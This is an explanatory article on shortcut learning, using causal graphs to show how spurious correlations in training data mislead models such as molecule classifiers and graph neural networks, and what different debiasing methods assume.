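# Causal graphs of training data bias: how shortcuts confound learned models and how to remove them

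## Shortcuts, confounding and causal graphs

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model predicts from features that merely correlate with the right answer in its training data. Such a model scores well on data that resemble the training set and fails where the correlation no longer holds. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, can show where the correlation comes from and therefore what it would take to remove it.

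A classifier can be trained to identify mutagenic molecules, which are liable to cause genetic mutations. Whether a molecule is mutagenic depends on the presence of certain functional groups, small clusters of atoms with a characteristic chemistry, such as the NO₂ group. In the training set, however, most mutagenic molecules also contain carbon rings. A classifier can do well by detecting rings, but it will then label a harmless molecule with a ring as mutagenic. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* as an illustration, without measurements.

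In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) took real molecules from a public database and labelled them with invented rules, so that they knew the right reason for each label. Under one rule, a molecule "binds" to a protein if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. A neural network trained on this rule reached an AUC of 0.995 on molecules it had not seen (AUC measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives; 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The researchers then took a molecule to which the network gave a 0.97 probability of binding, altered a few atoms in its rings and added one carbon between the rings and the amine. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but the network's probability fell to 0.20. The data contained 1,200 molecules for every combination of the three groups present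 or absent, so the network must have picked up on other fragments, which the researchers had not balanced.

In the mutagenicity example, the carbon ring is a shortcut feature, S, because it predicts the label in the training data through an association that may not hold elsewhere. The functional group is a causal feature, C, because its relation to the label comes from the mechanism of interest. Causal features include those that cause the label and, in what the literature calls anti-causal tasks, those that the label causes, as a disease causes a shadow on an X-ray. The association between the ring and the label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it is real in the data but does not come from the mechanism.

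*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "shortcut learning" for a set of failures that researchers had been describing separately, for instance as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines a shortcut behaviourally, as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but the stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns location, so its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters vary location independently of shape.

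Which features count as shortcuts depends on both the task and the data. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, discuss a standard dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in which water backgrounds correlate with waterbirds. The background is the shortcut if the task is to classify by the bird's body, but the body is the shortcut if the task is to classify by habitat. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove either type of correlation.

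### Chains, forks and colliders

Path diagrams go back to the early twentieth century. Researchers now use them to find out whether observational data can answer a causal question, a use that owes most to Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016), by Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, builds the few basic rules from three arrangements of three variables.

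In a chain, A → B → Z, A affects Z through B. For example, a school's funding affects its test scores, which affect how many of its pupils get into college. Funding and admissions are therefore associated, but among schools with the same test scores, funding gives no further information about admissions. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value, and conditioning on the middle variable of a chain removes the association between its ends.

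In a fork, A ← B → Z, the middle variable is a common cause, or confounder. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Conditioning on temperature removes the association, as in the chain.

A collider, A → B ← Z, behaves the opposite way. Suppose two people toss fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but given that the bell rang, the chance that the first coin shows heads is 2/3, and it drops to 1/2 if we learn that the second shows heads. Conditioning on the common effect makes the two causes informative about each other. Conditioning on something further downstream, such as an unreliable witness's report that the bell rang, does the same more weakly. This matters for training data because an analyst sees only the cases that got into the dataset, as Greenland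 and Pearl (2017) point out in *Causal Diagrams*. If two features each affect whether a case gets in, they can be associated in the dataset even if they are not in the wider world.

These pieces combine into longer paths. A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. With no conditioning, a path is open unless it contains a collider. Conditioning on the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path at that point, and conditioning on a collider, or on an effect of one, unblocks it there. A single block closes the whole path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent, whatever the equations behind the arrows. An open path does not guarantee dependence, because the associations along two open paths can in principle cancel.

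### One graph for the molecules

Suppose the molecules come from different chemical families, which the dataset does not record, and one family tends to have both carbon rings and the functional group. Call the family U, for an unobserved common cause. The graph has three arrows: U → C, U → S and C → Y, where Y is whether the molecule really is mutagenic. Exactly one path connects each pair of variables.

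| Pair | Path | Conditioning that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| U and C | U → C | none |
| U and S | U → S | none |
| C and Y | C → Y | none |
| C and S | C ← U → S | U |
| U and Y | U → C → Y | C |
| S and Y | S ← U → C → Y | U or C |

All six paths are initially open. The one in the last row is a problem because it makes rings predict mutagenicity even though they have no effect on it, since no arrow leaves S. This path begins with an arrow into S. A path from a supposed cause to an outcome is called a backdoor path if it begins with an arrow into the cause.

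In an invented example, half the molecules belong to the family. Within the family, 90% have the functional group and, independently, 90% have a ring. Outside it, 10% have each, again independently. If a molecule is mutagenic exactly when it has the functional group, then 82% of molecules with a ring are mutagenic (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 18% of those without.

Observing C differs from setting it. Among molecules that already have the functional group, 82% also have a ring, because having the group is evidence about the family. If a chemist instead attached the group to every molecule in the collection, regardless of family, the share with rings would stay at 50%. Pearl's notation for this intervention is do(C = 1), so P(S = 1 | C = 1) = 0.82 but P(S = 1 | do(C = 1)) = 0.5. In the graph, intervening on C deletes every arrow into C, here U → C, and keeps the others. Often nobody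 can run the experiment, but adjustment, which averages observed data over a suitable set of other variables, can sometimes recover the interventional probability without it.

### The label and the prediction

A trained classifier adds one more variable to the graph, its prediction Ŷ, with an arrow into Ŷ from each part of the input that affects it. If the classifier uses both features, these arrows are C → Ŷ and S → Ŷ.

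The arrow C → Y is a claim about chemistry, and only chemical evidence can confirm it. S → Ŷ is a claim about the model, so anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the ring, keeping everything else the same and running the model again. McCloskey and colleagues in effect did this with their extra carbon atom. Retraining can also remove S → Ŷ, but it cannot change C → Y. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses graphs of the second kind, where the outcome node is the algorithm's output, to find which features affect that output and which are only correlated with it because of confounding.

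With Ŷ in the graph, two paths run from C to the prediction: the direct arrow, and the backdoor path C ← U → S → Ŷ. Take the extreme case of a classifier that answers "mutagenic" whenever it detects a ring, so that the direct arrow is missing. On the invented data it is right 82% of the time, and it flags 82% of the molecules that have the functional group. It looks as if it responds to the group. But P(Ŷ = 1 | do(C = 1)) is 0.5, and so is P(Ŷ = 1 | do(C = 0)): adding or removing the group changes nothing. If the next batch of molecules reverses the link between family and rings, accuracy drops to 18%. (A classifier that uses both features also creates a collider, C → Ŷ ← S, so anyone who inspects only the flagged molecules will find group and ring associated in a way that the family does not account for.)

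Published graphs often blur the true label and the prediction. Sui and colleagues use Y for the prediction, which is consistent, but a reader who takes it for the true label will conclude that the functional group affects that label only through the network's internal representation. *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of recurring patterns in networks of linked nodes, calls Y "the label" in one sentence and "the prediction" a few lines later. In one of its experiments, a node whose true label is 1 sits in a ring-shaped pattern where most of its neighbours have label 0, and the model predicts 0. A graph that uses a single Y for both the label and the prediction cannot represent this error.

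The term "confounder" also needs care. Both papers use it for S, and *Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) similarly uses "confounding" for substructures in molecules. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for its causal sense, a common cause, which here means U. The looser use has some justification, since Greenland and Pearl count any variable on a confounding path as a confounder, and S is on the one from C to Ŷ. But it can lead readers to think S is the common cause and so expect a change in S to change C, which does not happen in this graph.

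### Message passing and empirical risk minimisation

Many of the models in this literature are graph neural networks, which take a graph of nodes and links as input. This input graph is unrelated to the causal graph. For a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. Each node starts with a vector of numbers that describes it. In every layer, each node combines its neighbours' vectors with its own, using learned weights, and stores the result as its new vector, a process called message passing. After one layer, an atom's vector reflects the atoms bonded to it. After two, it also reflects atoms two bonds away, and after three, the vector of every atom in a six-membered ring contains information about the whole ring. To classify a whole molecule, a readout step pools the atom vectors into one, and a final classifier turns that into probabilities. To classify a single node,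 the classifier uses that node's vector. In both cases, information about the ring and about the functional group ends up mixed in the same numbers.

Training usually means empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it looks for the model f that makes the average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between prediction and label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The formula contains predictions and labels and nothing else. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, observe, the spurious attribute does not enter into it, and neither does any record of which feature a correct prediction came from. A right answer obtained from the ring lowers the loss exactly as much as a right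 answer obtained from the functional group.

When S carries information about the label that C lacks, for example because the data record C with errors, the model with the lowest training loss uses S. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label beyond the core feature during training but adds none once the model is in use. In the molecule graph, C determines the label by itself, so a model that used C alone would have zero loss. This might suggest that shortcuts are harmless in such cases.

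Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a model can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. In their simplest experiment, one input coordinate equals the label exactly, a second agrees with it 90% of the time but is ten times larger, and 298 more are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classifies all of them correctly. On test data where the first coordinate still equals the label but the second agrees with it only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy is below 40%, which is worse than chance.

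The explanation lies in the optimiser. Many different weightings separate the training data, and gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the one that keeps every example a safe distance from the decision boundary with the smallest weights. The shortcut is a large coordinate that needs only a small weight, so gradient descent favours it. The model then memorises noise to fit the tenth of the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Puli and colleagues prove the result only for linear models with a strong and large-scale shortcut, but they report the same dependence on shortcuts in neural networks. The result is also evidence against defining shortcuts by the extra information they carry, since this one carried none.

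How strongly a model relies on a shortcut depends on the details of training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, and found that they learned colour early and the digit's shape only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the reliance on colour, but adding random noise to the images increased it. Their theory, which assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, predicts that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the digit's shape. So two models trained on the same data, with the same causal graph, can differ a good deal in the strength of the arrow S → Ŷ.

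## Drawing the causal graph of the training data

The molecule example assumed the three arrows in its graph. For a real dataset, someone has to decide on each arrow, and a wrong decision can lead to a remedy that throws away useful information and leaves the shortcut in place. Most of the graph depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, how the shortcut came to be associated with the label, and whether some part of the input mixes the shortcut and the label.

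Let X be the whole input, such as the text of a review. S can then be an attribute that influences part of the input, as the reviewer's sentiment influences some of the words.

### Does the input cause the label?

Suppose a shop wants to predict how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. If the shop wants to predict the star rating instead, the reviewer's verdict comes first and the text explains it, so the label causes the text. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call the first kind of task causal prediction and the second anti-causal prediction. Their example of an anti-causal task is reading handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

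The causal direction depends on both the input and the label, so the same input can appear in causal and anti-causal tasks. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) built one task of each kind from the same Amazon reviews. The causal task was to predict a review's helpfulness votes, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing".

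Getting the causal direction between input and label right often requires some knowledge of how people made the dataset. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs with labels such as "contradiction" and "entailment". Annotators received the label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so Veitch and colleagues treat the task as anti-causal. For medical images, the direction depends on the source of the label. If the label is a biopsy result, the disease causes both the label and the image. If it is a radiologist's reading of the image, the image causes the label.

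The causal direction determines which distribution should stay fixed when the data change. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism of nature doesn't depend on the distribution of its inputs. In a causal task, P(Y | X) should therefore stay the same when P(X) changes. In an anti-causal task, P(X | Y) should stay the same, while P(Y | X) changes with the frequency of the labels. For example, the same shadow on an X-ray is stronger evidence of a disease during an epidemic. The assumption also implies that extra unlabeled inputs, which improve the estimate of P(X), should help in anti-causal tasks but not in causal ones. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks agreed with this prediction, and that similar results hold for language tasks.

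### Where does the link between shortcut and label come from?

One possible source is a common cause. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, book reviewers are more positive than clothing reviewers, and book buyers are also more likely to vote a review helpful. Product type is then U, with arrows into both sentiment and helpfulness. Positive words predict helpfulness votes even if sentiment doesn't affect how people vote.

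Selection into the dataset can create an association between variables that have no common cause. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies get but only excellent horror films do. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each genre has 1,000 films, half of them good. Suppose also that 80% of romantic comedies get 100 reviews regardless of quality, while 80% of good horror films do but only 10% of bad ones. The dataset then holds 400 good and 400 bad romantic comedies, but 400 good and 50 bad horror films. Genre and quality are unrelated across all 2,000 films, yet in the dataset 89% of horror films are good, compared with 50% of romantic comedies.

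Let K = 1 mean that a film got into the dataset. The graph then contains the collider Y → K ← S, with K fixed at 1. Selection on both variables creates an association here because quality affects inclusion more for one genre than for the other. If bad films of either genre got in at an eighth of the rate of good ones, 89% of the included films in each genre would be good, and genre would again carry no information about quality.

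The label can also influence the shortcut. The waterbird dataset consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and 95% of the waterbirds have a water background. The background was chosen based on the label, so the arrow is Y → S. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) classifies the negation words in MNLI the same way, because annotators who had to write a contradiction tended to use "not".

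Finally, S can affect the recorded label. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a dataset in which a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports, less accurately in some languages than in others. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) uses the term "annotation disparity" for such cases, where groups are diagnosed or labelled by different criteria. The graph then needs separate nodes for the disease and the recorded label, because language affects only the label.

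An arrow from S into the recorded label does most harm when the model can also recover S from the input. Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient attribute. For each combination, they relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them on clean data. They found no significant loss of accuracy where a separate classifier could identify the group from the image with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to identify. The AUC for sex ranged from 0.64 on one set of retinal images to 0.99 on one set of chest X-rays. An analyst can measure how strongly S shows in X by training a classifier to predict S from X.

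In causal tasks, a common cause and selection imply different relationships between C and S. With a common cause, the graph is C → Y ← U → S. The label is a collider, so C and S are independent in the data as a whole but associated among examples with the same label. With selection, the graph is C → Y → K ← S. Conditioning on K associates C with S, and holding the label fixed removes the association. The two cases therefore need different training penalties. In anti-causal tasks the difference doesn't matter here, because the label causes C (C ← Y) and holding Y fixed makes C and S independent in both cases.

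### Is part of the input entangled?

Veitch and colleagues split the input by its causal relations to Y and S, without saying what the parts mean. This avoids having to list every property of a text that might affect the label, such as topic, tone and writing quality, which would be infeasible.

- C is the part that S does not influence. In the helpfulness task, the topic of the review might belong here.
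- The trace of S is the part that has no causal link to Y. An adjective that conveys enthusiasm and tells the reader nothing useful is an example.
- The entangled part, M, is linked to both. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful, so S → M → Y.

A trained model uses the trace because the trace is a proxy for S, and S predicts Y through a common cause or selection. This is why changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" can alter a prediction of helpfulness.

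In an anti-causal task, Y and S both cause M (Y → M ← S). In an example from Veitch and colleagues, Y is a film's rating, S is its genre, and the entangled feature M is the name of the comedy actor Adam Sandler in a review. Suppose Sandler appears in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. Among reviews that name him, rating and genre are then informative about each other, even if they are unrelated across all films. This happens because M is a collider, and any model that takes the text as input conditions on it.

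The association between shortcut and label is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | C, S,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once C and S are known, the rest of the input says nothing more about the label. The association then comes only from a common cause or from selection, and C would be enough to predict the label if that source disappeared. Veitch and colleagues constructed a nearly ideal case by tossing a coin for each review and attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to the words "the" and "and" accordingly. They then resampled the reviews so that the coin predicted the score. Since those words carry almost no information about a product, nothing of value mixes with the shortcut.

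When the condition fails, removing the influence of S gives up accuracy that the model could have had everywhere. In an extreme case from the same paper, the input is a single bit that equals 1 only when Y and S are both 1. If Y and S are independent fair coins, a model that reads the bit is right 75% of the time. A model whose predictions must not change with S has to ignore the bit, so it is right half the time. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst judge whether a dependence like this is spurious for the task. In the helpfulness example, a shop might reasonably want to reward detailed reviews even if enthusiasm produced the detail.

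Entanglement is common in medicine. Jones and Glocker give the example of hospitals that scan patients at different stages of a disease because their referral policies for ultrasound differ. The hospital's location then affects how the disease itself looks, so no part of the image shows the disease independently of location.

### Two graphs for classifying graphs

Researchers who classify whole graphs, such as molecules, mostly work with two standard drawings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, assume that a causal subgraph C and a shortcut subgraph S together make up the input. The environment E, for instance the laboratory that ran an assay, affects S but not C. With noise terms left out, the equations are:

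- Fully informative causal subgraph: Y = f(C), S = g(C, E)
- Partly informative causal subgraph: Y = f(C), S = g(Y, E)

In the fully informative case C produces the shortcut, and S adds nothing about the label once C is known. In the partly informative case the label itself produces the shortcut. Labels usually contain some noise that C doesn't account for, and S picks up that noise along with the rest of Y, so it can add information. (If C determined Y exactly, S could add nothing in either case. The distinction rests on the noise that the equations omit.)

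S can even predict Y better than C does. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) shows this with Y = C + noise and S = Y + noise, all Gaussian. If C and the noise in Y both have variance 1 and the noise in S has variance 0.1, the best prediction of Y has a mean squared error of 1 from C alone, about 0.095 from S alone, and 0.091 from both. A learner that minimises training loss will therefore rely almost entirely on S.

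If the causal subgraph is fully informative, a learner can search for the smallest subgraph that contains all the graph's information about the label and discard the rest without losing training accuracy. If it is only partly informative, the same search keeps the shortcut. Removing the shortcut then worsens the fit to the training data and requires other information, such as an association between S and Y that varies between environments. Forcing C and S to be independent among examples with the same label suits the partly informative graph (C → Y → S). But in the fully informative graph C acts on S directly, so the constraint would generally remove part of C as well.

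Chen and colleagues argue that earlier methods for extracting causal subgraphs each assume one data-generating causal graph and fail on data generated by others. They also trained networks to distinguish graphs containing a house-shaped pattern from graphs containing a cycle, using training data in which most houses appeared with a hexagon. As this bias grew stronger, accuracy on unbiased graphs dropped steeply under empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, did not solve the problem.

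In the earlier molecule graph, S ← U → C → Y, rings give no further information about mutagenicity once the functional group is known, as in the fully informative case. Veitch and colleagues don't cover this graph, since they connect S to the label and not to C. They name this as the main limitation of their work, because their method discards more information than it needs to if C and S share a cause.

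### What the data can settle

An analyst who has recorded S can test whether it is associated with Y. Most of the other independences a graph implies involve C, and these can't be tested directly because C isn't observed separately from the rest of the input. Even if C were observed, several graphs would still fit the data, because different graphs can imply the same independences.

The simplest case has only two variables. X → Y and Y → X both allow any joint distribution, so independence tests cannot distinguish them. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that an extra assumption can identify the direction. If the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise, the data fit this form in only one direction, apart from exceptions such as a linear function with Gaussian noise. The analyst regresses each variable on the other and checks in which direction the residuals are independent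 of the predictor. If neither direction fits, the noise may not be additive or there may be a hidden common cause. This method works for two real-valued measurements but is of little direct use for an image and a class label.

Graphs relating C, S and Y can be grouped by the independences they imply among those variables. C → Y → S, C ← Y → S and C ← Y ← U → S all imply C ⊥ S | Y and no other independence among the three. A disagreement over a popular benchmark of coloured digits therefore matters little. Kaur and colleagues draw the digit's shape as a cause of the label, while Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, draw the label as a cause of the image, but both graphs make shape and colour independent given the label.

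Other graphs that imply the same independences differ in ways that matter more. A hidden common cause of Y and S (C → Y ← U → S) and labels that S itself distorts (C → Y ← S) both imply C ⊥ S, but the recorded labels can be correct in the first case, while the second requires relabeling the data. Similarly, S ← C → Y and S ← U → C → Y both imply S ⊥ Y | C. If C is a molecule's functional group and S is its rings, adding the group changes the rings only in the first graph, where C acts on S. Jones and Glocker make the general point that for any training set, one can construct opposing causal models that fit equally well but disagree on whether a given remedy is right. Allowing for selection adds more possible graphs. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) studies a summary diagram that represents all the graphs consistent with a set of independences,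 including graphs with selection. One can draw only the causal conclusions that hold in all of these graphs.

Data from several environments can narrow things down. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure for the case where C causes Y, environments differ in S but not in C, and the analyst has recorded every shortcut attribute:

1. If Y ⊥ E | S, the link between S and Y comes from selection. The path is E → S → K ← Y, and holding S fixed blocks it.
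2. If not, but X ⊥ E | S, Y, the label acts on the shortcut. In Y → S ← E, holding S fixed associates the label with the environment, but holding Y fixed too separates E from the rest of the input.
3. Otherwise there is a common cause. In C → Y ← U → S ← E, both S and Y are colliders, so holding them fixed opens a path from the environment all the way to C.

The procedure fails if C also varies between environments, for example because more women visit one of the hospitals. Kaur and colleagues conclude that a person then has to supply the answer.

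Behnam and Wang try to automate the choice. Their method learns a representation of the input, measures how badly it violates the independence implied by each of three candidate graphs, and picks the graph with the smallest violation. On simulated data with 5,000 examples it chose correctly in at least 95% of runs, but with 500 examples it identified the anti-causal graph in only 68%. The results on real images are less convincing. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven object classes, and they trained on three styles at a time. The method chose the anti-causal graph when they left out paintings or sketches, and a graph in which the image causes the label when they left out photographs or cartoons. A statistical test rejected all three candidates every time. Leaving out a style cannot change how the remaining pictures got their labels, so the choice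 seems to depend more on the mix of environments than on the causal process. On the coloured digits the method chose the anti-causal graph in 92% of runs, but its accuracy on a two-class test with the colours reversed was only 45%, which is below chance.

Records of how people collected the data are usually a better guide. For a set of satellite images with land-use labels, Kaur and colleagues reason that some regions are over-represented for certain labels because their images were easier to collect. Nobody chose a region by looking at the label, which rules out both Y → S and selection and leaves a common cause. In a set of tissue slides, hospitals stain the slides differently, but the staining is unrelated to whether the tissue contains a tumour, so hospital and label are independent. These arguments require knowing only the type of link between one attribute and the label, which is much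 easier to establish than a complete causal graph.

The table lists the graph for each answer, assuming no entangled part.

| What the analyst believes | Graph | Independence implied |
|---|---|---|
| Input causes label; S and Y share a cause | C → Y ← U → S | C ⊥ S |
| Input causes label; selection depends on S and Y | C → Y → K ← S, with K = 1 | C ⊥ S given Y |
| Label causes input; shared cause or selection | C ← Y ← U → S, or C ← Y → K ← S with K = 1 | C ⊥ S given Y |
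| Label produces the shortcut (partly informative C) | C → Y → S | C ⊥ S given Y |
| S distorts the recorded label | C → recorded label ← S | C ⊥ S |
| C produces the shortcut (fully informative C) | S ← C → Y | S ⊥ Y given C |
| C and S share a cause (the molecules) | S ← U → C → Y | S ⊥ Y given C |

An entangled part M adds the path S → M → Y if the input causes the label, or Y → M ← S if the label causes the input. In the second row, M also breaks the independence, because Y becomes a collider between C and M.

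## How recurring subgraphs become shortcuts in graph neural networks

In the earlier examples each molecule had a single label, but in other data every node of a graph has its own. In a telephone network, for instance, a graph neural network can classify each account as a scammer's or an ordinary customer's, using the account's features and those of its neighbours. Graph neural networks work well under homophily, when linked nodes tend to have the same label. They often do worse under heterophily, when linked nodes tend to have different labels, as when scammers mostly call ordinary customers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to recurring patterns of links, which they believe act as shortcuts in heterophilic graphs. Their experiments show a large loss of accuracy, but the evidence that shortcuts cause it is weak.

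### Cycles, grids and houses

Wang and colleagues define an inductive subgraph by two conditions. First, a node and its neighbours form a particular structure and have similar features. Second, the nodes in that structure either share one label or follow a fixed pattern of labels, such as the top node always being in class 1. A network that has learned the pattern from some copies of the subgraph can apply it to the rest. The definition does not specify the mechanism that produces the labels, so an inductive subgraph can be a causal feature or a shortcut.

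The study used four synthetic datasets from *GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced them to test a tool for explaining predictions. Each dataset consists of a base graph with many copies of a small motif attached:

- Tree-Cycles has six-node cycles on a binary tree, and the label is whether a node belongs to a cycle.
- Tree-Grid has three-by-three grids in place of the cycles.
- BA-Shapes has five-node "houses" on a random graph of 300 nodes. Its four labels are top, middle and bottom of a house, and outside any house.
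- BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight labels, four for each.

Wang and colleagues measured heterophily as the share of links that join nodes with different labels. They raised it by repeatedly giving nodes labels unlike their neighbours', and stopped when 50 rounds brought no further increase. They trained three standard networks at each level of heterophily. GCN averages the neighbours' vectors with fixed weights, GAT learns the weights, and GraphSAGE handles a node's own vector separately from its neighbours'. The table shows accuracy at the lowest and highest heterophily, averaged over five training runs.

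| Dataset | Heterophily | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.098 → 0.500 | 0.988 → 0.545 | 0.994 → 0.591 | 0.960 → 0.569 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.055 → 0.500 | 0.991 → 0.532 | 0.882 → 0.613 | 0.821 → 0.580 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.200 → 0.750 | 0.957 → 0.614 | 0.971 → 0.584 | 0.993 → 0.602 |
| BA-Community | 0.264 → 0.850 | 0.842 → 0.501 | 0.839 → 0.464 | 0.801 → 0.512 |

To find out what the GCN relied on, they applied PGExplainer, a tool that picks out the links that most influence a trained network's prediction. At low heterophily, it highlighted the cycle around a node in Tree-Cycles, and the network correctly predicted label 1. At high heterophily, it highlighted the cycle around the same node, but most of the other nodes in the cycle now had label 0. The network predicted 0 for the node, although its label was still 1.

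The training loss fell quickly at low heterophily but initially rose at high heterophily. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network picks up the recurring subgraph early because it is easy to learn, and that the subgraph then misleads it. They base a causal graph and a debiasing method on this conclusion.

### The gain from one round of message passing

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for how a subgraph affects the class information in a node's vector. It extends a theorem from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Yan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021). The theorem assumes two classes and a network without nonlinear steps. The average feature vector is μ in class 1 and −ρμ in class 2, which makes the average over all nodes zero. One round of message passing then multiplies a node's expected vector by a gain

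G = [1 + W((1 + ρ)h − ρ)] / (d + 1), with h = βh_S + (1 − β)h_R.

- d is the node's number of neighbours. The 1 added to it stands for the node itself.
- W is the total weight of the neighbours' messages. It equals d if every neighbour has as many links as the node.
- ρ is the ratio of class 1 to class 2 nodes, so ρ = 1 means balanced classes. (For a node in class 2, 1/ρ takes its place.)
- h_S is the probability that a neighbour inside the inductive subgraph has the node's own label, and h_R is the same probability for the remaining neighbours.
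- β is the share of W that comes from neighbours inside the subgraph.

The formula follows from averaging. A neighbour with the same label contributes the node's own class mean, and a neighbour with the other label contributes −ρ times that mean. The expected contribution per unit of weight is therefore h − ρ(1 − h) = (1 + ρ)h − ρ.

Suppose a node has d = 4, W = 4 and ρ = 1, and its neighbours inside the subgraph rarely share its label (h_S = 0.1), while its other neighbours share it half the time (h_R = 0.5).

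| β | h | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.136 |
| 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.44 |

Class information disappears when the gain is near zero, but Wang and colleagues treat a falling gain as a loss of that information. A gain of −0.12 puts class 1 nodes at −0.12μ and class 2 nodes at 0.12μ. The classes have swapped sides and are almost as far apart as with a gain of 0.136, so the final classifier only has to learn the reversed sign. In this example, a subgraph that supplies all of the weight leaves the classes further apart than one that supplies a tenth of it.

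In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in which nodes of one class have feature 0, nodes of the other have feature 1, and every link joins the two classes. Averaging over neighbours turns each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, so the classes remain perfectly separable after any number of layers. They also tested two real networks of linked web pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, where only about a fifth of links join nodes with the same label. A carefully tuned GCN reached 68% accuracy on Chameleon and 54% on Squirrel, compared with 48% and 32% for a network that ignored the links. Five variants designed for heterophily all scored below the GCN. Yan and colleagues likewise prove that movement towards the other class raises the error rate only under a further condition, which fails when the classes swap places.

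A negative gain does harm when only some nodes have it. If half the nodes in each class have a gain of 0.136 and the other half −0.12, the class averages are 0.008μ and −0.008μ. The network then cannot separate the classes unless something else, such as the number of links, shows which nodes are in the subgraph. Ma and colleagues use a different approach to reach the same condition, that a GCN can do well if nodes with the same label have similar neighbourhoods and nodes with different labels have different ones.

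Wang and colleagues also warn that gains below 1 shrink the class signal layer by layer. But with balanced classes and W = d, the gain is below 1 in any graph that is not perfectly homophilic. If a node has four neighbours and 90% of them share its label on average, G is 0.84. Averaging five independent vectors also cuts feature noise to 45% of its original level, so the classes can become easier to tell apart even as the signal shrinks.

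The proof works for any division of a node's neighbours into two groups, provided the neighbours within each group are statistically interchangeable, so S need not be a recurring pattern. The formula also cannot explain the synthetic study if all nodes there have identical features, because the two class means are then equal, so μ is zero and both sides of the equation are zero whatever the gain.

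### Did the networks take a shortcut?

The original Tree-Cycles label recorded whether a node belonged to a cycle, but the new label depends on what the relabelling procedure did to that node. Lower accuracy may simply mean that the new labels are hard to predict from the graph.

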